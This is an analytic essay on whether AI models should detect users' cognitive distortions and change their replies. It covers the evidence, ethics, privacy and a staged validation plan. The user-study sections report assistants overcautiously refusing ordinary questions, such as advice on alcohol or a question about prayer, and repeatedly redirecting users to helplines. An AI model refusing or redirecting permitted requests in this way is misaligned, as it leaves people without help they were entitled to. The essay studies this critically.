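These distortions are hard to find in the quoted text. The woman uses "always" and "never", but she uses them to report what people tell her and what she has not done. "Good for nothing" is someone else's sweeping judgement of her. Her own conclusion, that she can't tolerate the abuse, is reasonable.

If a gate made the assistant answer each label in the usual CBT way, the assistant might respond to overgeneralisation by asking about times when her husband was kind. For emotional reasoning, it might point out that feeling mistreated doesn't prove mistreatment, and for all-or-nothing thinking, it might look for a middle ground between a good marriage and an unbearable one. All three replies would invite her to doubt her own account of the abuse, and might encourage her to stay. A better reply would ask whether she is safe and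 whether she is thinking of suicide, then tell her where abused women can get help.

The usual tests would not reveal this problem. The human annotators also found a distortion in this letter, so researchers would count a program's flag on it as correct. If the program answered "overgeneralisation", they would count the type as correct too. Measured error rates therefore leave out harm from labels that annotators and programs both get wrong.

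In the second letter, a mother writes about her five-year-old daughter, who asked to see a doctor because she heard voices but couldn't see anyone speaking. The girl said it had happened in a reading circle at school, where she thought someone had called her stupid. GPT-4 usually labelled this letter as personalisation (misplaced self-blame). The study quotes only the beginning of the letter, so the mother may have blamed herself in the rest of it.

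A gate that responded to personalisation might make the assistant reassure the mother that the voices are not her fault. That would be kind, but it could distract from the daughter's request for a doctor. The daughter is the person most likely to suffer from this mistake, and she isn't the user. GPT-4o usually found no distortion, so a gate based on its label would have let the assistant answer the mother as usual.

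### Whether a distorted thought is false

Calling a thought distorted suggests that it is wrong. The best-known challenge to this assumption is depressive realism, the theory that depressed people judge some things more accurately than others do. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to press or not press a button, watch whether a light came on, and judge how much control they had over it. The true amount of control is

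ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press),

where P means probability. If the light comes on 75% of the time either way, ΔP is zero and the button does nothing. Depressed students were better at recognising when they had no control, as *Illusions of causality* recounts.

The depressed students may have done better because they pressed the button less. If the light comes on in 75% of 40 rounds regardless of the button, someone who presses 30 times will see it follow a press about 22 times, while someone who presses ten times will see this only seven or eight times. The first person sees far more coincidences that look like control. Both *Illusions of causality* and *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* propose this explanation. If it is right, the depressed students were more accurate without being better at reasoning.

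Later studies have found that depressed people have little or no advantage in accuracy. *Depressive realism* (2012) pooled 75 studies of 7,305 people and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too optimistic on average, the depressed group by 0.14 and the others by 0.29. *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, a much larger analysis by Yeung, Lam and Chan, covers 33,043 people and finds that depressed people were less accurate by 0.09 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52.5% of the time. *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, by Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), found that the original effect did not replicate reliably.

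On this evidence, an assistant has no reason to assume that a depressed user's judgement is better or worse than anyone else's. However, many of these experiments used artificial tasks, such as judging how much control one has over a light. Guessing why a friend hasn't called is very different, because the facts are ambiguous and depressed people tend towards negative interpretations.

Since a distortion lies in the reasoning, a distorted thought can also be true. For example, someone might hastily assume that a silent friend is angry and be right. CBT also deals with unhelpful thoughts, whether or not they are false. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) describes cognitive restructuring as helping clients notice and change "unhelpful thoughts". The thought "I may never find another job at my age" could be accurate but not worth dwelling on in the middle of the night.

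The assistant can't tell what is unhelpful without knowing what the user wants. A therapist and client can agree on this in advance, but a gate acts without that agreement. It could also take away a belief that is helping the user. *In the Twisted Fairytale of Human Agency* argues that irrational beliefs sometimes help people keep functioning at a critical time, and that some mental health problems emerge when people give up such beliefs.

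### Paternalism and disbelief

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. But he allowed a bystander to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if the man doesn't know of the danger and there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him doesn't go against what he wants.

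The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Soft paternalism permits this only when the person may not understand what they are doing or may not be choosing freely, as with the man at the bridge. Hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is informed and voluntary.

Soft paternalism offers a stronger argument for a crisis signal than for distortion gates. The argument for gates is that a user who mistakes a guess for a fact may be about to act on an error. But in Mill's example, the bystander who stops someone from crossing a bridge knows that it is unsafe, while the assistant only suspects that the user is wrong. The assistant also nearly always has time to warn the user and leave the decision to them. In a crisis, however, someone in acute distress may be about to do something irreversible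 that they would not choose in a calmer state.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) raises a different objection. It defines testimonial injustice as prejudice causing a listener to give a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves, as when police disbelieve a driver because he is Black. Innocent mistakes don't count, so a random false flag would not qualify. A gate would come closer to testimonial injustice if it treated people who sound depressed as unreliable about their own lives. The woman in the abusive marriage could fairly complain that the assistant had treated her report of what others did as evidence of how she thinks.

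The two objections apply to each gate action differently.

| Gate action | Interference with the user | Effect on the user's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Softer tone | Slight, but the user may not know about it | None if the content stays the same |
| Question | Slight, since the user can ignore it | Small if the assistant would ask anyone the same thing |
| Comment on the thought | Presses a view the user didn't ask for | Large if it treats an accurate report as an error |
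| Helpline notice | Slight if it accompanies an answer, greater if it replaces one | Can suggest that the assistant doubts the user is coping |
| Switch to another model | May withhold help, perhaps without the user knowing | Treats the user as vulnerable without hearing their side |
| Alert to a person | Severe, since it exposes something private | May override the user's statement that they are safe |

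*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers users' motives from their behaviour, warns that AI output often sounds authoritative and hides the subjective judgements behind it. If an assistant tells a user "That's mind reading", it sounds like an expert finding, even when it rests on a classifier's guess. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a rule against paternalism in a specification written for AI research, which says the model should explain risks the user may have missed and then respect the user's choice. An assistant could follow that rule by giving a reason to doubt a thought, such as another explanation for a friend's silence, without judging the user's thinking.

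### Consent, age and the effects of doing nothing

Consent is the simplest answer to the charge of paternalism. A user could switch on a setting that lets the assistant question negative thoughts, or name an emergency contact. Accepting long terms of service is much weaker consent, because few people would expect them to cover an assessment of their thinking. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) said she tells all her patients about her duty to act if she fears they will kill themselves. An assistant could give a similar explanation before a user confides in it.

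Mill excluded children from his principle, and adults may sometimes have to protect a child who objects. Even then, a particular intervention may not help. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues that a teenager who is opening up for the first time may find a standard helpline referral invalidating and be less willing to seek help again.

Defenders of a gate can also reply that an assistant influences users even when it leaves their thoughts alone. One woman interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) felt her chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she said. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overriding users damages trust and that complying uncritically neglects a duty of care, and it criticises AI developers for treating these extremes as the only options. But an assistant can avoid automatic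 agreement without scoring users' thoughts.

When the assistant is wrong, asking about a thought does less damage than labelling it, and it can also leave the user in charge. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations lists replies that return a decision to the user, including "What matters most to you here?" But questions can also do harm. The same woman in Vecchione and colleagues' study said that a chatbot's continued questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist later resolved the problem. An assistant that asks about a thought should therefore be ready to drop the subject.

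An assistant should also be able to accept it when a user turns down a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how 11 chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts does this. Four AI judges assessed 200 replies from different stages of these conversations. Depending on the judge, 50% to 63% of the replies asked about the user's safety and 53% to 61% offered to keep talking, which respects the user's decision without ignoring the danger.

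### What users say about being redirected or challenged

Interviews and surveys can show how people feel when they receive such replies. Most of this research concerns refusals, referrals and emotional support in general, and none of the four studies below tested a distortion gate.

| Study | Who took part | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|
| Purohit and Heuer | 20 UK adults who reported a diagnosis such as depression, anxiety or PTSD | People with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or related diagnoses; all participants had had therapy |
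| Tang and colleagues | 32 users and 21 professionals in the US; 6 users and 10 professionals also gave interviews | People outside the US; no participant was under 18 |
| *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* | 53 US adults who had turned to AI in a crisis, and 16 experts | Under-18s and people who had not used AI in a crisis |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 18 US adults who used a chatbot for support at least weekly | People in acute distress and people who had stopped using chatbots |

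Purohit and Heuer's participants wanted safeguards but did not want companies to ban mental health conversations. When a 55-year-old woman with PTSD told ChatGPT that she felt really low, it advised her to call her GP, which she found "actually very helpful". Another woman wanted guidelines because a suicidal person might lack the insight to recognise the need for help. A 53-year-old man complained that ChatGPT had never given him a questionnaire to gauge how bad his problem was, and instead "goes in kind of blind".

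Some participants also welcomed help with their thinking. When one man was worried about work, ChatGPT asked whether he had spoken to anyone and whether he could raise the matter with his manager. Another participant valued being able to reject the advice and ask for something else. These people had chosen to discuss their problems with an assistant, and their experience of therapy may have helped them use these conversations.

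Tang and colleagues heard more complaints, partly because they were studying refusals. One man mentioned that alcohol affected him more as he aged, and the assistant said it could not give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt infantilised and watched, because the assistant no longer seemed to be on his side. Another user said that once she had learned to recognise hidden redirection, she found it worse than an open refusal because it was harder to tell what was going on. Her complaint suggests that even a softer tone, the mildest gate action, could reduce users' trust if they discover why the tone changed.

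A reply can help even if it is unwelcome at first. One man became angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later decided that it "did the right thing". He also said he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Someone without nearby care might have judged the same advice differently.

In the survey, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate examples of refusals from 1, extremely harmful, to 7, extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to neutral. The examples came mainly from news stories and Reddit complaints, so they are a poor guide to how often refusals do harm. The professionals generally favoured referring people to human care, although one worried that being given only a crisis number could feel as if the AI was "hanging up on them". She suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would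 rather use.

People who have been in a crisis give the most direct evidence on helplines. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts of crisis conversations with chatbots through Mental Health America's website and newsletter. About two thirds of the respondents were women and almost half were White. None reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", eventually went to sleep.

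However, 60% of respondents took some other positive step, such as using a coping technique, contacting a professional or talking to a friend or relative. The survey had no comparison group, so some might have done this anyway. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. The survey is therefore weak evidence against showing a helpline to someone in immediate danger.

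Their accounts also show how alerting a relative could go wrong. One respondent, who lived in a homophobic area, was distressed about their LGBTQ+ identity and had not told family or friends about it. Another's only support was a boyfriend, with whom they were having problems. Letting users choose the contact reduces this risk, but the person they choose may later become the cause of a crisis.

Users can want a chatbot to challenge them and still dislike having their thoughts classified. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants wished that the chatbot would "fight with me a little bit more", and others had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. A man in the same study preferred AI to therapists who "just kind of label it" and offer a few quick fixes.

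### Who receives more of the errors

The most direct evidence of a problem concerns teenagers. Kuber and colleagues found that detectors trained on adults' English questions did little better than chance on Dutch teenagers' forum posts. The averaged scores don't show whether the detectors mainly missed distortions or flagged posts without any, so teenagers could receive too many interventions, too few, or both. The researchers also warn that repeated interventions could frustrate or distress young people.

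The evidence on people writing in a second language is indirect. Of the 25 datasets in a table by Sage and colleagues, 19 are in English, and the table doesn't show how many of the writers were native speakers. Machine translation into Dutch hardly affected the score in Kuber and colleagues' test, but a fluent translation is very different from English written by a learner. A detector could mistake a learner's limited vocabulary for a sweeping belief. For example, someone who doesn't know softer expressions may write "my boss always hates my work" when they mean "my boss often criticises my work".

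Autistic users who write very literally, or who state firm personal rules, might also set off a detector more often. This concern is based on how detectors work, not on a measured difference. Purohit and Heuer studied the experiences of a sample that included five people with ADHD and one with autism, but they did not test a detector. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, a disabled woman described suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature, which ignored what she could do and, she said, could cause more distress. So the same reply can harm some users more than others, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

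A detector could also misclassify religious language. "I must fast tomorrow" could look like a "should" statement, although the writer may simply be describing a practice they value. One of Tang and colleagues' participants asked ChatGPT about ritual uses of a prayer, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't break curses for her. She found this insulting and blamed Western assumptions built into the system. Her account shows that an assistant can misread religious practice, but because it concerns a safety refusal, it doesn't show how often a distortion detector would do so.

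### The privacy cost of reading minds from text

A distortion label adds something to a user's record that the user didn't choose to disclose. A person may tell an assistant about an argument with a sister without expecting it to store "catastrophises about family". Some of Purohit and Heuer's participants took care to leave out identifying details, which would protect them from some risks but not from being labelled, because the label is inferred from how they write.

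Legal protection is also weaker than many users may assume. Vecchione and colleagues explain that conversations with general chatbots fall outside HIPAA, the US law that protects health records, and that courts can demand them as evidence. A company's terms may also allow it to share conversations or train models on them. A stored distortion label could be more damaging than the original message, because it is easy to search for and looks like a clinical finding even when it is wrong.

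A developer could reduce the risk by using a score for one reply and then deleting it. *Behavior Latticing* recommends explicit consent, user control over what the system collects, and openness about how its inferences affect the output. These measures help, but the study also identifies a problem with the experience of being "perceived" by an AI. A user may dislike having a machine draw conclusions about their mind even if nobody else sees the conclusions.

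Scoring users' thoughts for distortions could make an assistant less useful for safety. A third of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI because they feared that other people would judge them. If they learned that the assistant was scoring their thoughts, some might stop confiding in it, and it would then miss explicit signs of crisis as well as distortions.

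## How a gate based on distortions would be validated

A gate can fail in several ways, and each needs its own study. The detector may misclassify messages, or work only on text like its training data. It may find nothing beyond what the assistant already detects. Even if the detector is excellent, the gate's action may irritate users without helping them. It makes sense to start with the studies that change nothing for users, because a gate that fails those can be rejected before it affects anyone.

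A gate might ask an open question when it detects catastrophising. For example, if a user writes, "My landlord wants a meeting. I'm going to lose the flat," the assistant asks, "What makes you think you'll lose it?" before giving any advice.

| Step | What it must show before the next begins | Done for distortion detectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the target and the gate action | Trained raters can apply the written definition | In part: datasets define distortion types, but not what an assistant should do about them |
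| Interview writers | Raters who know the facts agree well enough to score a detector | Unclear: the raters in Therapist Q&A and in Tauscher and colleagues' study worked from text |
| Test on new people and new text | The detector still works on real assistant conversations | In part: Kuber and colleagues tried teenagers' forum posts, with poor results |
| Silent run | Scores are accurate for each large group of users and stay accurate | Unclear: Stamatis and colleagues audited stored conversations, but for suicide and self-harm |
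| Added value | The score finds people whom simpler methods miss | In part: Wang and colleagues improved predictions of depression, not of danger |
| Randomised trial | Users with the gate do better than users without it | Unclear: Menzel and colleagues ran a trial of a breakup chatbot, which had no gate |
| Monitoring | The benefit lasts | Unclear |

"Unclear" means that the nearest published work concerns something else. A company could also have taken one of these steps without publishing the result.

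Three reporting guidelines for medical AI cover most of the validation sequence. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a prediction model should report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to an older checklist for diagnostic tests. DECIDE-AI covers early, small studies of AI systems in live clinical use. These guidelines specify what researchers should disclose but set no minimum standard for results, so a study could follow all of them even if its detector were useless.

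### Fixing the target and the gate action

Sage and colleagues recommend using Burns's list by default and ask researchers to justify any departure from it. Burns treats catastrophising as part of magnification, so this gate needs its own definition of catastrophising. One option is to define it as treating a bad outcome as much more likely, or much worse, than the facts known to the writer support. The developer also has to specify how much text the detector reads. For example, "I'm going to lose the flat" may be a realistic prediction if the user mentioned two months of unpaid rent three messages earlier.

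A developer who calls the gate a safety measure is also claiming that the people it flags are more likely than others to be in danger. Testing that claim requires separate labels.

The developer should define the gate action just as precisely, by writing down the exact question, a limit such as one question per conversation, and what the assistant does if the user ignores the question. Any check for a crisis signal should run first. The developer should also set the threshold in the plan, because choosing it after seeing the results makes a detector look better than it is. Under *the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers should state which thresholds they set in advance.

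Trained raters should then apply the definition to a fresh batch of messages. If their kappa is low, the developer should rewrite the definition before collecting more data.

### Asking writers what they knew

Raters who see only a message have to guess the facts behind it. An interview with the writer can supply them:

1. A user who has agreed to take part talks to an interviewer within a day of sending a message. The sample includes messages that the detector did not flag.
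2. The interviewer, who doesn't know the detector's score, asks what went through the user's mind, how likely the bad outcome seemed and what the user knew at the time.
3. Three clinicians separately read the message and the interview. Each answers "catastrophising", "not catastrophising" or "can't tell".
4. Three other clinicians judge the message alone.

The user's fear of eviction was reasonable if the landlord had already sent two eviction warnings, but it was catastrophising if the user had never missed a payment and the landlord had mentioned replacing the boiler.

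Comparing the two panels would show how well clinicians can identify distortions from the message alone. If the clinicians who saw only the message matched the interview panel 70% of the time, a detector that reads only the message would be unlikely to do much better. The developer should then give it more of the conversation or choose another target.

Interviews should take place before the meeting with the landlord, because a user who knows how it went may misremember how likely eviction had seemed. An interviewer's questions resemble a therapist's, so they can change the thought they are meant to measure. People willing to discuss their fears with a stranger may also not be typical users. Collins and colleagues' checklist covers some of these problems. Under it, researchers should report the raters' qualifications and demographic characteristics, and any steps they took to keep raters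 from seeing information that could sway them.

The developer should keep all three clinicians' answers so that it can score the detector separately on messages on which the clinicians disagreed. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* describes a dataset from which the researchers removed samples without a consensus, which makes any test on it easier than real use.

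Repeated labelling by a language model can't replace this work, because GPT-4's labels in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* were consistent, but nobody could establish that they were right.

### Testing on real conversations

The next test uses conversations between an assistant and people whose messages were not used in training. It should include the material that assistants receive, such as pasted emails, fiction and requests for code.

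A crisis filter's false positive rate can vary widely between datasets. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a specificity of 0.992 on a dataset from the filter's maker, Verily, and 0.859 on one from NVIDIA, while sensitivity was similar, at 0.990 and 0.982. The filter therefore flagged 0.8% of harmless messages in the first dataset and 14.1% in the second. If 0.15% of messages showed a crisis, about 16% of its flags would be correct with the 0.8% false positive rate, but only 1% with the 14.1% rate.

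Simulated conversations are easier to collect, but they can be unrealistic or not hard enough for the models being tested. Stamatis and colleagues reran four published safety tests, and every model scored close to 100% on two of them, so those two tests can no longer show which models are better.

### How many conversations

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of users in crisis the gate would pick out. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the formula

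N = s × (1 − s) ÷ (SE² × p),

where s is the expected sensitivity, p is the base rate and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. They suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, or 5 points either side. That requires a standard error of 0.05 ÷ 1.96 = 0.0255. For an expected sensitivity of 80%, the number of true cases is

0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0255² = 246.

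At a base rate of 0.15%, finding 246 cases takes about 164,000 randomly sampled conversations. If the target were catastrophising itself and it appeared in 2% of conversations, about 12,300 would be enough. Riley's *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* recommends also sizing such a study for calibration and net benefit, which may require a larger sample.

Small studies leave a lot of uncertainty. The judge in the Ash audit caught all six cases in the random sample, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

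*An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, which deals with medical records, suggests reviewing more of the records that a program flags, since true cases are more common among them. The illustrative crisis detector flags 51,125 of a million conversations, including 1,200 crises, and misses 300 crises among the rest. If clinicians label 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations, they should find about 235 crises among the flagged ones and three among the unflagged.

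Dividing 235 by 238 would suggest a sensitivity of 99%, which is far too high because the sample contains too few unflagged conversations. *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers* warns that ignoring unequal sampling can severely bias estimates of accuracy. The remedy is to weight each conversation by the number it represents. Each flagged conversation stands for about five, and each unflagged one for about 95, so

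sensitivity = (235 × 5.11) ÷ (235 × 5.11 + 3 × 94.9) = 0.81.

The weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate unstable. If the clinicians happened to find one missed crisis instead of three, the estimated sensitivity would rise to 93%, and if they found six, it would fall to 68%. The 10,000 flagged conversations give a precise figure for the share of flags that are right, but the missed crises are all among the unflagged conversations.

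A better design also samples extra conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 100,000 conversations closest below the threshold contain 270 of the 300 missed crises. The following sample would then estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points.

| Group | Conversations per million | Crises | Number labelled | Crises expected in sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
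| Flagged | 51,125 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 235 | 5.1 |
| Near misses | 100,000 | 270 | 28,000 | 76 | 3.6 |
| All others | 848,875 | 30 | 27,000 | 1 | 31.4 |

This takes 65,000 labels instead of 164,000. The saving depends on missed crises scoring near the threshold, and some won't. For example, the Ash user who wrote in a private code might have scored close to zero. If the last group contained more such cases than expected, each one found would count as 31, and the estimate would become much less precise. Leaving that group out to save money would hide these cases. The labels are also less useful for testing a different detector, because different conversations would score near its threshold.

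Stamatis and colleagues made a similar check on near misses. In September, their judge flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of its four runs. None turned out to be a case of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that had gone without crisis resources.

### Can a language model do the labelling?

Even 65,000 conversations are a lot for clinicians to read, so a developer will want a language model to label most of them. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a related task. They simulated 90 conversations in which language models played users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it asked about the risk directly.

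The clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, and a GPT-4o judge using the same rating form reached 0.81 with their consensus. This is good agreement for such a task, but four different judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the consensus put in the most harmful category. If such a judge supplied the labels for a detector, crises that both missed would be counted as correct negatives, and the detector would look more sensitive than it is.

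An earlier version of the test did much worse. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the judge gave its top rating 88% of the time, while clinicians gave it 46% of the time. For the later study, the clinicians trained together and used the same 30-item form as the judge. That probably helped, though other parts of the test may have changed too.

Bentley and colleagues' simulated users were a weaker part of the study. The researchers told some to be open about suicidal thoughts and others to be vague, but the clinicians' ratings matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. Agreement between the judge and the clinicians appeared stronger when users disclosed a lot, so it may be lower for the indirect messages that a distortion gate is meant to catch. The researchers and raters all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the test, which makes an outside replication more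 valuable.

For the catastrophising gate, the developer could have clinicians label a random sample of each group in the table and use the judge for the rest. The clinicians' labels would show how often the judge is wrong, including on conversations it labels harmless.

### The silent run

In a silent run, the detector scores live conversations, but the assistant replies without using the scores. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that, unlike a test on stored data, a silent run can reveal missing inputs, delays and an unmanageable number of alerts. For example, the developer may find that the detector would trigger a question about catastrophising in 8% of conversations when the earlier test suggested 2%.

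The run should also check calibration, which is whether the scores match how often raters find the distortion. Raters should find catastrophising in about three quarters of the messages scored around 0.75. If they find it in only 150 of 500, the scores are far too high, and a threshold of 0.70 would trigger the question for many people whose fears are reasonable. The developer could correct the scores or raise the threshold, but would have to check the result on new conversations.

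An acceptable average can hide poor results for one group. Collins and colleagues ask for results with confidence intervals in key subgroups, which here should include teenagers and people writing in a second language. With 200 undistorted messages from a group and a false alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 4 points, which is small enough to notice a rate twice as high as everyone else's. Developers often don't know a user's age or first language, though, and guessing these from the text would create another privacy problem. Volunteers who share these details are a better source, even if they aren't fully representative.

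The validation run should last long enough to show drift, a change in accuracy over time. Accuracy may change during exam season, when more users write about failure, or during a recession, when more write about losing their homes. Updating the assistant can also cause drift, because its replies affect what users write next.

Running the gate silently still raises ethical questions. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that hospital studies of this kind typically still go through an expedited ethics review in the US. People reviewing messages may come across a user in immediate danger, so the plan has to say whether they can contact that user, and the assistant's existing crisis protections must stay on. In the Ash audit, the researchers couldn't identify users, which protected privacy but also meant that a reviewer who found a missed crisis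 couldn't reach the person.

### Does the score add anything?

An accurate catastrophising detector can still be redundant if a crisis detector is already in place. Suppose the crisis detector misses 300 crises in a million conversations, and the catastrophising detector flags 2% of the conversations that the crisis detector passed, or about 19,000. If those include 45 of the missed crises, about one in 420 people who get the question is in crisis. Asking the same number of people at random would reach only about six of the 300, so the catastrophising score would be helping to find crises that the existing detector missed.

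The assistant may already be able to find those 45 people. To test this, the developer should give it the whole conversation, ask whether the user might be in danger, and set its threshold so that it also flags 19,000 conversations. If it finds 60 of the missed crises, the developer should use the assistant's own judgement instead of the distortion score. If it finds 40, combining the two may still be worthwhile, but only if the distortion score catches people the assistant misses. The comparison should use the best current model, since a detector that helped a model from 2024 may add nothing to later ones.

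The question might also help everyone equally. To test this, the developer could ask a small group of consenting users the open question at random, whatever their score, and compare how much it helps people with high and low scores. If someone calmly planning a house move benefits as much from "What makes you think so?" as the user who fears eviction, the assistant should ask it more often. The detector is useful only if the question helps more when the score is high, or if it annoys people when the score is low.

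### Randomising users

The trial should randomise users rather than messages, because being asked a question on Monday may affect what someone is willing to write on Friday. The detector runs for everyone, but only half the users get the question when it fires. Both groups keep the usual crisis protections.

Most users will never trigger the gate, so the main comparison should include only those who do, in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

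n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d².

Detecting a small effect of 0.1 would require 1,568 people per group. If 5% of users trigger the gate, the developer would have to enrol about 31,400 people per group to get that many. Averaging over all users would dilute the effect to 0.005 and raise the requirement to about 627,000 per group.

Reply experiments have mostly measured how people felt immediately afterwards. A trial of a gate should follow its participants for longer and look for harm as well as benefit.

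| Outcome | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | A rating from 0 to 10 the next day | People who feel worse may not answer |
| Help-seeking | Contact with a friend, professional or helpline within two weeks | Someone whose fear was groundless may not need help |
| Feeling judged | Agreement with "The assistant treated me as if I wasn't thinking straight" | Users may resent something else the assistant wrote |
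| Leaving | Closing the chat after the question, or not returning within a month | A user may leave to phone a friend |
| Later disclosure | Mentions of distress or suicidal thoughts over three months | Fewer mentions could mean recovery or silence |

Later disclosure is the outcome that matters most for safety. To measure it, researchers could also ask users, in a survey outside the assistant, whether they had felt distressed and chosen not to mention it.

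Users who know that the assistant may question catastrophising could write differently or notice every question, but if the developer tells them nothing, it is experimenting on people who may be distressed without their consent. A reasonable compromise is to tell volunteers that the study compares ways of responding to worries, explain the possible harms, let them leave at any time and give them the details afterwards. Teenagers need a separate trial with its own safeguards, because results from adults may not apply to them.

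Suicide attempts will probably be too rare for the trial to show whether the question affects their rate. If none occurs among n users, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a rate of 3/n would produce no attempts about 5% of the time. With no attempts among 10,000 users who got the question, the rate could be as high as one in 3,300. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 people in each group, all of whom had triggered the gate. The trial can therefore rule out only large increases in serious harm, and the developer should decide beforehand how large an increase it must rule out.

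### Monitoring and stopping

The developer should write the stopping rules before the trial, and people with no stake in the product should apply them. One rule might pause the gate after any serious event that an independent clinician thinks the question may have contributed to. Another might stop the trial if the share of people leaving is clearly more than two percentage points higher with the gate. Early checks need stricter limits, because someone who checks the data every week will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. Even so, stopping for harm should require less evidence than claiming a benefit.

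If the trial succeeds, the checks continue after launch. Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", and a result from one version of an assistant may not hold for the next. Each month, clinicians could label 400 conversations in which the gate fired. If 60% of the flags were correct, a sample of that size would estimate the percentage to within about 5 percentage points. If the assistant model is replaced, or if the detector, its threshold or the wording of the question changes, validation should restart from the earliest step affected.

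A small group of users should continue without the gate so that the developer can see whether it still helps. Later assistants may ask a tenant who fears eviction why they expect it, even without the gate. The difference between the two groups would then shrink, and the developer could remove the gate and stop scoring users' thoughts.
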